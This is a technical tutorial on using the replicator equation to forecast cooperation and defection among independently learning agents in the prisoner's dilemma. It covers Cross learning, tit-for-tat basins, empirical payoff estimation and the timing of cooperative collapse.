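# Using replicator dynamics to predict defection among independently trained AI agents

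## The prisoner's dilemma, independent learners and the replicator equation

Multi-agent reinforcement learning studies AI agents that learn by trial and error in a shared setting, where each agent's reward depends partly on what the others do. These agents can start out cooperating and then drift into exploiting one another. The replicator equation, from evolutionary game theory, offers a way to predict that drift. It describes how the share of each type in a population grows or shrinks according to how well that type does. For some simple learning rules, it also approximates how an agent's probabilities of choosing each action change as it learns. Anyone who knows the game and the learning rule can then calculate how the agents' behaviour should change without training them.

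### The game

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The standard letters for the payoffs are T for defecting on a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating with a defector. The payoffs can be any numbers that satisfy T > R > P > S. The usual values are T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, which Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues (2015) also use in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning*. In each cell below, player A's payoff comes first.

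| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting gives A more points either way, so game theorists say that it *dominates* cooperating. The same holds if B randomises, cooperating with probability $y$. A then gets $3y$ on average by cooperating and $5y + (1-y) = 1 + 4y$ by defecting. The advantage of defecting is $1 + y$, so it lies between 1 and 2 points whatever B does.

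A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies from which no player gains by switching alone. Mutual defection is one, since a player who switches to cooperating drops from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not, since a player who switches to defecting goes from 3 to 5. The game has no other equilibrium, and both players do worse in it than they would by cooperating. (For repeated play, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) adds the condition that R exceed the average of T and S, so that taking turns at exploiting each other can't beat steady cooperation. Here 3 exceeds 2.5.)

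The analysis so far describes players' incentives, but not how or how quickly they move from cooperation to defection. It also assumes that players know the payoff table, which learning agents usually don't.

### Two agents learning at once

*Independent learners* each update from their own rewards and treat the other agents as part of the environment. The word "independent" refers only to the updating, so two independent learners may well play each other every round of training.

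Suppose two such agents, A and B, each cooperate with probability 0.8. Both use Cross learning, a rule from *A Stochastic Learning Model of Economic Behavior* (Cross, 1973). After each round, an agent raises the probability of the action it just played by a fraction of that probability's distance from 1, and the fraction is proportional to the reward. If a reward of 5 closes 10% of the distance, a reward of 3 closes 6%, a reward of 1 closes 2%, and a reward of 0 changes nothing.

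In round one both agents happen to cooperate. Each gets 3, and each one's probability of cooperating rises from 0.8 to 0.812. In round two A defects while B cooperates. A gets 5, and its probability of cooperating falls to about 0.73. B gets 0, and its probability stays at 0.812. In round three both defect, each gets 1, and the probabilities fall to about 0.72 for A and 0.80 for B.

So the first round pushed both agents towards cooperation, even though defecting would have paid more, because the rule uses only the reward an agent received and not what the other action would have earned. Defections are rare at this stage, but each one against a cooperator changes the probabilities a lot, so over many rounds the average change is towards defection.

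Before round one, B could expect an average of 2.4 points from cooperating and 4.2 from defecting. After round three, those averages are about 2.15 and 3.86. The payoff table is the same and B has hardly changed, but both options are worth less to B because A has learned. Bloembergen and colleagues describe an agent in this position as pursuing a moving target. The general term is *non-stationarity*, which means that the rewards for an agent's actions change over time.

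The difficulty would disappear if A stopped learning, even if A still acted at random. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) notes that ordinary single-agent algorithms suffice against opponents that have stopped learning. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) states that treating the other agents as part of the environment is exact when their behaviour is fixed, but fails when all the agents learn together. The standard proofs that a learner will find its best policy then no longer apply.

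In the prisoner's dilemma played without memory, A's learning changes how much B gains by defecting, but it can't make cooperation B's better action. The advantage of defecting is $1 + x$, where $x$ is A's probability of cooperating, so it is always positive. This doesn't determine the path or speed of learning, which the replicator equation describes.

### The equation for one population

Picture a large population in which each member belongs to a fixed type and meets others at random. Write $x_i$ for the share of type $i$, $f_i$ for its average payoff against the current population, and $\bar{f}$ for the average payoff of everyone. The replicator equation is

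$$\dot{x}_i = x_i\,\big[f_i(x) - \bar{f}(x)\big],$$

where $\dot{x}_i$ is the rate at which the share changes. The bracket sets the direction: a type that beats the average grows and a type that trails it shrinks. The factor $x_i$ in front reflects the fact that growth comes from existing members. A type with no members stays absent, however well it would have done.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy derives the equation from discrete generations. The next generation's share of cooperators is the present share multiplied by the cooperators' fitness and divided by average fitness. Subtracting the present share gives the change per generation, and if that change is small, a differential equation approximates it. This version divides the bracket by average fitness, which Bloembergen and colleagues do not do. Because average fitness is positive and the same for both types, dividing by it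 changes how fast the population moves but not its direction, so two analysts using different versions of the replicator equation could disagree about timing.

With only two types the equation gets simpler. Let $x$ now be the share of cooperators. The average payoff is a mixture of the two types' payoffs, and a line of algebra gives

$$\dot{x} = x(1-x)\,(f_C - f_D) = -x(1-x)(1+x)$$

for payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. The last factor is the advantage of defecting from before. The product $x(1-x)$ is largest when the population is evenly split and close to zero near either end. At $x = 0.5$ the share of cooperators falls at a rate of 0.375 per unit of time, and at $x = 0.99$ at about 0.02, although the incentive to defect is *stronger* at 0.99. A cooperative population can therefore look settled for quite a while before it collapses.

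### The equation for two agents

Two learning agents need an equation each, because each has its own probabilities and may have its own payoffs. Let the vectors $\mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbf{y}$ hold the agents' action probabilities and the matrices $A$ and $B$ their payoffs. Then

$$\dot{x}_i = x_i\big[(A\mathbf{y})_i - \mathbf{x}^{\top}A\mathbf{y}\big], \qquad \dot{y}_i = y_i\big[(\mathbf{x}^{\top}B)_i - \mathbf{x}^{\top}B\mathbf{y}\big].$$

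The term $(A\mathbf{y})_i$ is what action $i$ earns the first agent against the second agent's current behaviour, and $\mathbf{x}^{\top}A\mathbf{y}$ is what the first agent earns on average. For the prisoner's dilemma one number per agent is enough, the probability of cooperating:

$$\dot{x} = -x(1-x)(1+y), \qquad \dot{y} = -y(1-y)(1+x).$$

The second agent's $y$ appears in the first agent's equation and vice versa, so each agent's learning speed depends on the other's current probability. If both start with the same probability, their probabilities stay equal and the two equations reduce to the one-population equation.

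### Rest points, stability and basins

Because a single number describes the one-population case, a line can show all of it. The arrows give the direction of movement.

```
all defect                              all cooperate
    ●───◄───────◄───────◄───────◄───────○
  x = 0                                 x = 1
```

A *rest point* is a state at which the population stops changing. There are two here, full cooperation (the open circle) at one end and full defection (the filled circle) at the other. *Evolutionary game theory and multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Tuyls and Nowé, 2005) defines a rest point as *asymptotically stable* if any path that starts close enough to it stays close and converges to it. Full defection meets both conditions, but full cooperation meets neither, since a population with one defector in a thousand moves away and does not return.

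Full cooperation is a rest point only because there are no defectors to multiply. Tuyls and Nowé note that every Nash equilibrium is a rest point but some rest points are not Nash equilibria. Full cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is one of these. A forecaster who only solves for $\dot{x} = 0$ will report it as an end state, even though any small share of defectors would grow and displace the cooperators.

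The *basin of attraction* of a rest point is the set of starting points from which the population reaches it. For full defection, this is the whole line except the right-hand end. With two agents, it is every starting point at which both have some chance of defecting. An agent that starts with zero chance of defecting never tries it, so it never learns how much reward defecting brings.

In the prisoner's dilemma, one basin covers nearly every starting point, so the starting point hardly affects the outcome. It matters much more in the stag hunt, another game that Bloembergen and colleagues analyse. Two hunters get 4 each if both hunt stag, a lone stag hunter gets 1, and a hare hunter gets 3 whatever the other does. Stag is the better choice only when more than two thirds of the others choose it. The share of stag hunters therefore has stable rest points at 0 and 1 and a dividing point at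 2/3, so a population that starts at 0.7 moves towards all stag, while one that starts at 0.6 moves towards all hare. Garrido-Merchán applies these terms to training, where a rest point is a converged run and a basin is the set of initialisations that share a limit.

### Learning and selection

So far $x$ has stood for two different things, and the same equation describes both. In the first, a fixed set of agents learns, and $x$ is the probability that an agent cooperates. Tuyls and Nowé compare this to a population of ideas in one decision-maker's mind, where the ideas that dominate depend on experience. In the second, agents don't learn but keep their types, and $x$ is the share of cooperative agents, which changes because successful types spread. This could happen to deployed AI agents if their users copied the ones that earned most and dropped the rest.

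A cooperation rate of 30% could mean that every agent cooperates three times in ten, or that three agents in ten always cooperate. An analyst has to examine individual agents to tell which. The replicator equation describes change through learning only if the average effect of the agents' update rule matches the equation, and change through selection only if agents are copied or replaced in a way that tracks payoffs. Agents that a developer trained separately and then left unchanged don't meet the condition for learning, though they may meet the one for selection.

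### What a forecast has to contain

A complete forecast includes the end state, the time to reach it, the starting points for which it holds and the learning rule it assumes. In the game above, for example, two Cross learners that make very small updates approach mutual defection if both start with any probability of cooperating below 1. If both start at 0.9, they reach 0.1 after about 3.0 units of the equation's time. If they start at 0.999, falling to 0.1 takes about 5.4 units. The number of rounds in a unit depends on the step size, which is how far one experience moves an agent's probabilities.

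The learning rule is probably the easiest of these to leave out, and the others depend on it. For instance, in the same game and from the same starting point, agents that always continue some random exploration settle at a level of cooperation above zero.

### Three sources of non-stationarity

Rewards can change because the other agents are learning or because the environment changes, as when a shared fishery runs low and mutual restraint no longer yields the same reward. Someone outside the system can also change them, such as an operator who rewrites the reward function halfway through training. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues restrict their survey to changes caused by other agents, and exclude dynamic environments with no other active agents.

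The coupled equations account for both agents learning at once. A's learning enters B's equation through $x$, so a forecaster doesn't need to correct separately for the changing opponent. Sato and Crutchfield (2002), in *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems*, derived equations of this kind from two reinforcement learners that receive no information about the game except their own rewards. Their derivation assumes that learning is slow compared with interaction, so that each agent's behaviour is nearly constant while the other gathers experience. An opponent that switches strategy abruptly violates that assumption. The agents' strategies also may never settle, since Sato and Crutchfield found cycles and chaos in rock-paper-scissors.

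The equations as written do not include the other two sources. The payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 are constants, so if a shrinking fishery or an operator changes them, the forecast describes a game the agents are no longer playing.

### From Cross to the 2015 survey

Cross published his rule in 1973 as a model of how firms adjust in markets. In the same year the biologists Maynard Smith and Price popularised the evolutionarily stable strategy, which a small group of mutants cannot displace. Taylor and Jonker in 1978 and Zeeman in 1979 supplied the replicator equation, but the two lines of work were not connected until Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, proved that a learning model like Cross's converges to the equation as its steps shrink. They called this a "non-biological interpretation" of evolutionary game theory. Computer scientists then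 extended the link. In 2003 Tuyls and colleagues applied it to Q-learning, a standard algorithm in which an agent keeps a running estimate of each action's long-run reward, and in 2010 Kaisers and Tuyls modified Q-learning to follow the predicted paths more closely. In 2015 Bloembergen and colleagues surveyed equations for half a dozen families of learning rule, most of them for games with a single state and a short list of actions. They found that nobody had yet tried to derive an equation for games with many states and continuous actions.

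## Writing down the game the agents play

A forecaster has to decide which behaviors compete before filling in their payoffs. The table in the previous section listed single actions, cooperate and defect. It could instead list whole strategies for a repeated game, such as copying the other agent's last action. The replicator equation has the same form in both cases, but the two choices can lead to opposite forecasts.

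### Tit-for-tat against always-defect

Suppose two agents play the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, and after every round they play another with probability 0.8. With this *continuation probability* $\delta$, a match lasts $1/(1-\delta) = 5$ rounds on average. Some agents always defect. The others play *tit-for-tat*: they cooperate in the first round and then copy the opponent's last action.

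Two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout and each earn 3 a round, or 15 over an average game of five rounds. Against always-defect, tit-for-tat earns 0 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an average total of 4. The defector earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an average total of 9. Two defectors each earn 1 a round, or 5 on average. The table gives the row strategy's payoff.

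| | against tit-for-tat | against always-defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | 15 | 4 |
| **Always-defect** | 9 | 5 |

If $x$ is the share of tit-for-tat, it earns $15x + 4(1-x) = 4 + 11x$ on average, and always-defect earns $9x + 5(1-x) = 5 + 4x$. The difference is $7x - 1$, so

$$\dot{x} = x(1-x)(7x-1).$$

Tit-for-tat spreads once its share exceeds 1/7, or about 14%. A population that starts with 20% tit-for-tat ends up all tit-for-tat, while one that starts with 10% ends up all defecting. If the game is written with single actions instead, every population with any defection ends up all defecting.

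The reversal comes from the later rounds. Against a tit-for-tat player, a defector earns 2 points more than a cooperator would in round one (5 instead of 3) and 2 points less in every round after that (1 instead of 3). A table of single actions omits these later losses. Biologists call this mechanism direct reciprocity, as *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation* notes.

For general payoffs the threshold is

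$$x^* = \frac{P-S}{(P-S) + G}, \qquad G = \frac{R-\delta P}{1-\delta} - T,$$

where $G$ is how much more tit-for-tat earns than always-defect against a tit-for-tat opponent. The threshold depends heavily on how long matches last:

| Continuation probability | Average rounds | Share tit-for-tat needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | never spreads |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 1/2 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 1/7 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1/17 |

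Experimental economists call this number *sizeBAD*, the size of the basin of attraction of always-defect. They usually define it with *grim trigger*, which cooperates until someone defects and then defects forever. Grim trigger earns the same as tit-for-tat in all the matches above.

Tuyls and Parsons (2007), in *What evolutionary game theory tells us about multiagent learning*, point out that basin size measures how likely an outcome is if every starting point is equally likely. Under that assumption, tit-for-tat would win six times in seven. But agents that come out of training mostly defecting start near zero, where tit-for-tat always loses. Schaefer (2023), in *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared sizeBAD, the size of always-defect's basin, with how often people cooperated in 24 laboratory versions of the game. Some versions produced little cooperation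 even though always-defect's basin covered only about a fifth of the line. People needn't follow the replicator equation, so this is only weak evidence against using it for learning algorithms.

### Choosing the unit

The unit of the game, an action or a strategy, should be whatever the learning or selection process changes as a whole. An agent without memory that adjusts its probability of cooperating after each round is choosing between actions. An agent that picks a rule, plays a whole match with it and updates on the total payoff is choosing between strategies, and so is a user who replaces one deployed agent with another. Agents that remember the last round but update after every round don't fit neatly into either category.

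In complicated games, it may only be workable to model whole strategies rather than individual moves. In *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues (2018) give the example of poker, where an analyst can list styles of play such as "aggressive", "tight" and "passive" instead of every possible move. They call this smaller game a *meta-game*. Tuyls and Parsons describe a similar analysis of auctions with ten traders, half using a bidding strategy that mimics people and half using an automated one. Under one set of auction rules, the replicator equation led to all traders using the automated strategy, and under another, to all of them using the human-like one.

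### Which strategies to list

After choosing strategies as the unit, the forecaster must decide which ones to include. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* observes that researchers often restrict the set to keep the mathematics tractable. This can make an outcome stable that would not be stable if more strategies were included.

Adding always-cooperate to the example reveals a way for defection to return that the two-strategy table leaves out. Always-cooperate earns 15 against itself and against tit-for-tat, the same as tit-for-tat earns, so once the defectors have gone, the equation leaves both strategies' shares unchanged. Chance can then raise the share of always-cooperate. A rare defector earns 25 against always-cooperate and 9 against tit-for-tat, while everyone else earns 15, so defectors do better than average and spread if always-cooperate exceeds 3/8 of the population.

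Theorists call this an indirect invasion, because a harmless newcomer makes it possible for a harmful one to invade. *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* attributes the stability of its equilibria partly to the short list of strategies, and cites a proof that no strategy resists indirect invasion when the list is unrestricted. Dal Bó and Pujals (2020) reach a more hopeful result in *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation*. They show that when players are patient and occasionally make mistakes, a large class of strategies keeps a large basin of attraction against any finite list of rivals. None of these strategies is unforgiving, so grim trigger is excluded, and the symmetric ones cooperate.

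A forecaster who predicts stable cooperation should list the strategies included in the model and rerun the forecast with a few plausible additions, such as always-cooperate.

### Firms that learn pricing rules

*Pigouvian Algorithmic Platform Design* (Norman, 2023) applied Cross learning to whole strategies. Two firms set prices in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, where cooperating means colluding against customers. Each firm chooses among 16 pricing rules. A rule specifies an action for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, so the list includes always-cooperate, always-defect, tit-for-tat and grim trigger. The two chosen rules play a long repeated game from a random starting point. Each firm then updates on its own average profit, the only result it sees.

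Norman started both firms with equal probability on every rule and ran 100 simulations of 50,000 updates at each of three step sizes. The firms' choices stayed spread over many rules with the largest step, but almost all the probability went to grim trigger with a step a hundredth as large. The same learning rule applied to single actions would have led to mutual defection.

The level of collusion in this outcome depends on how play begins. Two grim-trigger firms that start by cooperating collude fully. If they start from a random history, it often contains a defection and they never cooperate, so on average they earn only slightly over a quarter of the possible excess profit.

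The set-up also favours collusion because profits are long-run averages, so the loss from being exploited once almost disappears, as in the threshold formula when $\delta$ approaches 1. Norman proves that the points where learning settles in the small-step limit are equilibria, but does not explain why the firms reach this one rather than always-defect, which is also an equilibrium. His payoff matrix may partly explain this. Against an even mixture of all 16 rules, grim trigger earns about 0.355 on average and always-defect about 0.347, and no other rule earns more than grim trigger. The equation therefore favours grim trigger from the first step. Occasional pricing mistakes might undo the result, given what Dal Bó and Pujals found about unforgiving strategies.

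Norman then added a tax. Each firm pays the expected value of its own profit plus the *deadweight loss*, the part of customers' losses that nobody gains, which he sets at half the two firms' combined excess profit. After tax, a firm's payoff is minus the deadweight loss, so it does best with rules that keep prices competitive. When he reran the small-step simulations with the tax, most of the probability moved to always-defect, and the chance of both firms settling on grim trigger fell to 0.012. The scheme needs a platform that can see each firm's pricing rule and knows how the rules affect the other firm and the customers. Because the tax changes the payoff table, a forecaster needs to make a new forecast.

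### Multiplying the payoffs

Norman kept his payoffs between 0 and 1 because Cross learning uses them as fractions. Rescaling of this kind is common. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, for instance, multiplies repeated-game payoffs by $1-\delta$ to make them comparable with those of a single round. In the tit-for-tat example this turns 15, 9, 5 and 4 into 3, 1.8, 1 and 0.8, and the equation becomes

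$$\dot{x} = 0.2\,x(1-x)(7x-1).$$

The threshold is still 1/7 and the population passes through the same states, but it takes five times as long. In general, multiplying every payoff by a positive constant $c$ multiplies both $f_i$ and $\bar{f}$ by $c$, which changes only the speed. Adding a constant to every payoff has no effect, because it cancels in $f_i - \bar{f}$.

Multiplying the payoffs by a constant leaves the end state unchanged if two conditions hold. The agents must not explore with a fixed level of randomness, because larger payoffs would outweigh the randomness and move the end state. And with two separate learners, the constant must be the same for both. For example, if one learner starts with probability 0.5 of playing tit-for-tat and the other with 0.05, both end up playing tit-for-tat when their payoffs are on the same scale. But if the first learner's payoffs are ten times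 larger, it abandons tit-for-tat before the second has moved far, and both end up defecting.

### Estimating the table from play

The examples so far had known payoffs. For real agents, an analyst usually has to measure the payoffs, and researchers call the resulting game an *empirical game*. The basic method is to collect many matches for each pairing of strategies and average the payoffs. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) calls this direct estimation. Counting each strategy's pairing with itself, two strategies make three pairings and Norman's 16 make 136.

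With recorded play, the analyst must first work out which strategy each agent was using. *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025) derives its strategies by picking out distinct behaviours during play. This can fail in a cooperative population, because tit-for-tat, grim trigger and always-cooperate look identical until someone defects. Records without any defection therefore can't show what would happen if defectors arrived. If the agents are software, the analyst can run matches between them and defectors to find out.

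Sampling error is the next problem, and it can be large even when the strategies are perfectly predictable. In the example, tit-for-tat earns one point less than the number of rounds when it meets always-defect. The number of rounds has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of about 4.5. The average payoff over 20 matches therefore has a standard error of about 1, so an analyst could easily measure 3 instead of the true 4. The advantage of tit-for-tat then appears to be $8x - 2$, and the threshold moves from 1/7 to 1/4. For a population with 20% tit-for-tat, the forecast changes from full cooperation to full defection. Measuring 5 instead of 4 would remove the threshold altogether.

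Wellman and colleagues describe a method that can remove some of this error, called *control variates*, which corrects payoffs for measurable luck. In one supply-chain simulation, where each run took seven hours of computing, correcting for the level of customer demand cut the number of runs needed by up to half. Here the luck is in the match length, so an analyst who fits payoff against length and reads off the value at five rounds gets exactly 4. If the agents acted partly at random, some error would remain.

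A forecaster may want a guarantee for the whole table. As *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (2019) stresses, errors that matter little singly add up when an analyst looks for all the equilibria. If each of four independent estimates is within its margin 95% of the time, all four are within it only 81% of the time. Wellman and colleagues give a sufficient number of matches per pairing, based on Hoeffding's inequality:

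$$m \ge \frac{c^2 \ln(2K/q)}{2\varepsilon^2},$$

where $c$ is the range of possible payoffs, $K$ the number of table entries, $\varepsilon$ the permitted error and $q$ the permitted chance of exceeding it anywhere. For four entries, a range of 25 points, an error of 1 and a 5% chance of failure, the answer is about 1,590 matches. A bound that also uses the variance, from Bennett's inequality, needs about 290 if the variance is 20. Both tend to be cautious.

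These guarantees are mostly about equilibria. Tuyls and colleagues prove that if every entry is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, then at an equilibrium of the estimated game no player could gain more than $2\varepsilon$ in the real one by switching. That doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents will reach. All tit-for-tat and all defect are equilibria whether the disputed entry is 3 or 4, but the threshold between their basins moves. The forecaster therefore has to work out how errors in the entries affect the threshold. If every entry is within 0.25 of the truth, the threshold lies between 0.07 and 0.21.

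The *bootstrap* is a practical way to do this with existing data. The analyst draws matches at random from the records, with replacement, until each pairing has as many as before, then recomputes the table and the threshold. Repeating this a thousand times gives a spread of thresholds. Wiedenbeck, Cassell and Wellman (2014), in *Bootstrap Statistics for Empirical Games*, used the method to bound how much a player could gain by leaving an estimated equilibrium. Their 95% bounds held in roughly 92% to 99.7% of cases, depending on the game and the amount of data. They didn't test thresholds, so the accuracy may differ for those. They also recommend resampling whole matches to keep payoffs from the same match together.

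### Testing the forecast

A good payoff table shows what each strategy earns, but not whether the agents' behaviour follows those earnings. To check that, an analyst can estimate the payoffs from one set of matches, then watch how the strategies' shares change in separate populations. These populations should start on both sides of the threshold, outside its margin of error. If the threshold is between 7% and 21% tit-for-tat, for example, one population could start at 5% and another at 30%. The share of tit-for-tat players should fall in the first and rise in the second.

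It is better to test the predicted direction of change before its speed, because the equation's unit of time is unknown until the analyst matches it to real updates. The analyst can use an early stretch of data to set that unit and the rest to test the timing. If tit-for-tat declines from 30% as well, the agents may be learning single actions after all, or a strategy may be missing from the list.

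## Forecasting defection for Cross learners

For Cross learners, an analyst can calculate the replicator equation's unit of time, which has to be fitted to data for most agents. One unit is $1/\alpha$ rounds, where $\alpha$ is the step size, so the forecast can give how many rounds cooperation will take to collapse. The forecast is reliable when steps are small and the time is limited. With larger steps or unlimited time, Cross learners sometimes settle on cooperation, which the equation rules out.

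### The average effect of one round

Let $x$ be the probability that an agent cooperates and $u$ its reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. After each round the agent updates $x$ as follows:

$$x \leftarrow \begin{cases} x + \alpha u\,(1-x) & \text{after cooperating,}\\ x - \alpha u\,x & \text{after defecting.}\end{cases}$$

In both cases, the probability of the action just played moves toward 1 by a fraction $\alpha u$ of the remaining distance. Dividing the standard payoffs by 5 gives 1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0, which keeps $\alpha u$ between 0 and 1 for any step size $\alpha$ up to 1. The two agents whose first three rounds appeared earlier had $\alpha = 0.1$, so a reward of 5, scaled to 1, closed 10% of the distance.

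To find the average change, write $u_C$ and $u_D$ for the average rewards from cooperating and defecting against the other agent's current behaviour. The agent cooperates with probability $x$, and $x$ then rises by $\alpha u_C(1-x)$ on average. It defects with probability $1-x$, and $x$ then falls by $\alpha u_D x$ on average. Weighting each change by its probability gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta x] = x\cdot\alpha u_C(1-x) - (1-x)\cdot\alpha u_D\,x = \alpha\,x(1-x)\,(u_C-u_D).$$

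This is $\alpha$ times the right-hand side of the replicator equation. The difference $u_C - u_D$ appears only in the average, because reinforcing one action takes probability away from the other.

With the standard payoffs, the advantage of defecting against an agent that cooperates with probability $y$ was $1+y$ points. Dividing by 5 makes $u_C - u_D = -0.2(1+y)$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta x] = -0.2\,\alpha\,x(1-x)(1+y).$$

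Norman cites a 2004 result by Börgers, Morales and Sarin that makes Cross's rule a less arbitrary choice than it may look. They showed that any learning rule that is sure to improve an agent's performance from one round to the next in a constant environment must be a generalised form of Cross learning, in which the agent may first rescale or shift its payoffs.

### From the average to a single run

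Forecasters usually want to know what one pair of agents will do, but they can't tell much from a single round. If both agents cooperate half the time, $x$ changes by an average of $-0.075\alpha$ per round, with a standard deviation of about $0.29\alpha$, nearly four times as large. Over many rounds, the average changes add up in proportion to the number of rounds, while the random variation partly cancels and grows only with the square root of that number.

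In one unit of time, or $1/\alpha$ rounds, $x$ falls by about 0.075 on average, whatever the step size. The random scatter around that fall is about $0.29\sqrt{\alpha}$. At $\alpha = 0.01$ the scatter is 0.03, but at $\alpha = 0.1$ it is 0.09, which is larger than the fall itself. (These figures ignore the small changes in $x$ and $y$ during the unit.) So at $\alpha = 0.1$ the equation describes the average of many pairs better than it describes any one pair.

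Börgers and Sarin proved what happens as the step goes to zero. Start the learners and the equation from the same probabilities, and choose any finite time $t$ and any tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$. Let $x_m$ be an agent's probability after $m$ rounds and $x(t)$ the equation's solution. Then

$$\Pr\big(|x_m - x(t)| > \varepsilon\big) \to 0 \quad\text{as } \alpha \to 0 \text{ and } m\alpha \to t.$$

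The same holds for the other agent. The forecaster fixes the time before the step shrinks, so a later time may need a smaller step, and no single step size is guaranteed to work for all times. The theorem also doesn't give a number for how small the step must be, so rough estimates like the ones above are useful.

A working-paper version of the article covers a broader family of rules and gives conditions for this limit. When the conditions fail, Börgers and Sarin find that the limit combines the replicator equation with probability matching, in which an agent plays each action about as often as that action succeeds instead of settling on the better one. A forecaster should therefore check that the agents use Cross's own rule and not just a similar one.

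### How long the collapse takes

If both agents start with the same probability, $y = x$ throughout and the equation becomes

$$\dot{x} = -0.2\,x(1-x)(1+x) = -0.2\,x(1-x^2).$$

Separating the variables means integrating $1/[x(1-x^2)]$, which gives $\ln x - \tfrac12\ln(1-x^2)$. Therefore

$$\frac{x(t)}{\sqrt{1-x(t)^2}} = \frac{x(0)}{\sqrt{1-x(0)^2}}\;e^{-0.2t}.$$

The left-hand side is 2.065 at 90% cooperation and 0.1005 at 10%. The ratio is 20.5, its logarithm is 3.02, and dividing by 0.2 gives 15.1 units of time. At $\alpha = 0.01$ that is about 1,510 rounds, and at $\alpha = 0.001$ about 15,100.

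| Starting cooperation | Time to reach 10% | Rounds at α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8.7 | 870 |
| 90% | 15.1 | 1,510 |
| 99% | 21.2 | 2,120 |
| 99.9% | 27.0 | 2,700 |

Near full cooperation, cutting the rate of defection to a tenth makes cooperation last only about 5.8 time units longer, so cooperation that looks ten times as reliable doesn't last nearly ten times as long. Once cooperation is rare, it halves about every 3.5 time units.

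### Agents that start from different points

When the agents start apart, it is easier to work with the log-odds of cooperating, $L = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$. They are 0 at 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about −2.2 at 10%. Differentiating removes the factor $x(1-x)$:

$$\dot{L} = \frac{\dot{x}}{x(1-x)} = u_C - u_D = -0.2(1+y).$$

Since $y$ lies between 0 and 1, the log-odds fall at a rate between 0.2 and 0.4 per unit. A fall from 90% to 10% cooperation is a drop of 4.4 in the log-odds, so it takes between 11 and 22 units, whatever the other agent does. It takes 11 units against an opponent that always cooperates and 22 against one that always defects, because the advantage of defecting is twice as large against the cooperator.

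These bounds are useful when the analyst knows only one agent's learning rule. The analyst can also check recorded play quickly by plotting the log-odds against time. They should fall along a nearly straight line that becomes less steep as the other agent stops cooperating.

For two Cross learners with the same step size there is an exact relation between the paths. Dividing one agent's equation by the other's eliminates time, and integrating shows that

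$$\frac{x/(1-x)^2}{y/(1-y)^2}$$

stays constant. Suppose A starts at 90% and B at 50%, which makes the ratio 45. When B has fallen to 10%, after about 6 units, A still cooperates 66% of the time. A doesn't reach 10% until about 20 units have passed. Both agents end up defecting, but in the meantime B does much better than A. An analyst who put their average starting rate of 70% into the equal-start formula would miss this.

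The constant ratio also means that two agents that start close together stay close, which isn't true in every game. Realpe-Gomez, Szczesny and colleagues (2018), in *Fixation and escape times in stochastic game learning*, simulated Hawk-Dove, a contest over a prize in which each player does best to fight when the other yields. Their learners scored each action by what it would have earned and updated after a batch of rounds. This rule differs from Cross learning but also has the replicator equation as a limit. Under the equation, two learners that start with a 10% chance of fighting both converge to 50%. In the simulations, they approached 50%, but random differences then drove them apart until one always fought and the other always yielded. Chance determined which learner took which role. Larger batches reduced the noise, but the time before the learners settled grew only with the logarithm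 of the batch size. In such a game, a forecaster shouldn't rely on the solution for equal starting points, even if the agents start out identical.

### Locking in on cooperation by chance

In the replicator equation, every pair that starts with some probability of defecting ends up defecting, but real Cross learners can settle on cooperation. Each round of mutual cooperation makes the next more likely, and a lucky run early on can leave the probability of defecting so low that neither agent ever defects again. *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games* (2020) notes that a Cross learner's behaviour stops changing once a probability reaches 0 or 1. Agents can also lock into cooperation before reaching that point if their chance of defecting shrinks quickly enough.

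The probability of the simplest kind of lock-in, in which neither agent ever defects, can be worked out exactly. Mutual cooperation pays 0.6, so each such round multiplies an agent's probability of defecting by $1 - 0.6\alpha$. If both start at 50%, that probability is $0.5(1-0.6\alpha)^n$ after $n$ rounds of mutual cooperation. The chance that both agents cooperate in every round is

$$\prod_{n=0}^{\infty}\Big[1 - 0.5\,(1-0.6\alpha)^n\Big]^2,$$

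where the square is there because two agents must both cooperate. At $\alpha = 1$ the factors for one agent are 0.5, 0.8, 0.92, 0.968 and so on. Their product is about 0.35, and its square is about 12%. At $\alpha = 0.1$ the chance is about 3 in a billion. Replacing 0.5 with other starting probabilities of defecting gives the rest of this table.

| Starting cooperation | α = 1 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.01 |
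|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12% | 3 in a billion | about $10^{-84}$ |
| 90% | 71% | 3.3% | about $10^{-15}$ |
| 99% | 97% | 72% | 3.5% |

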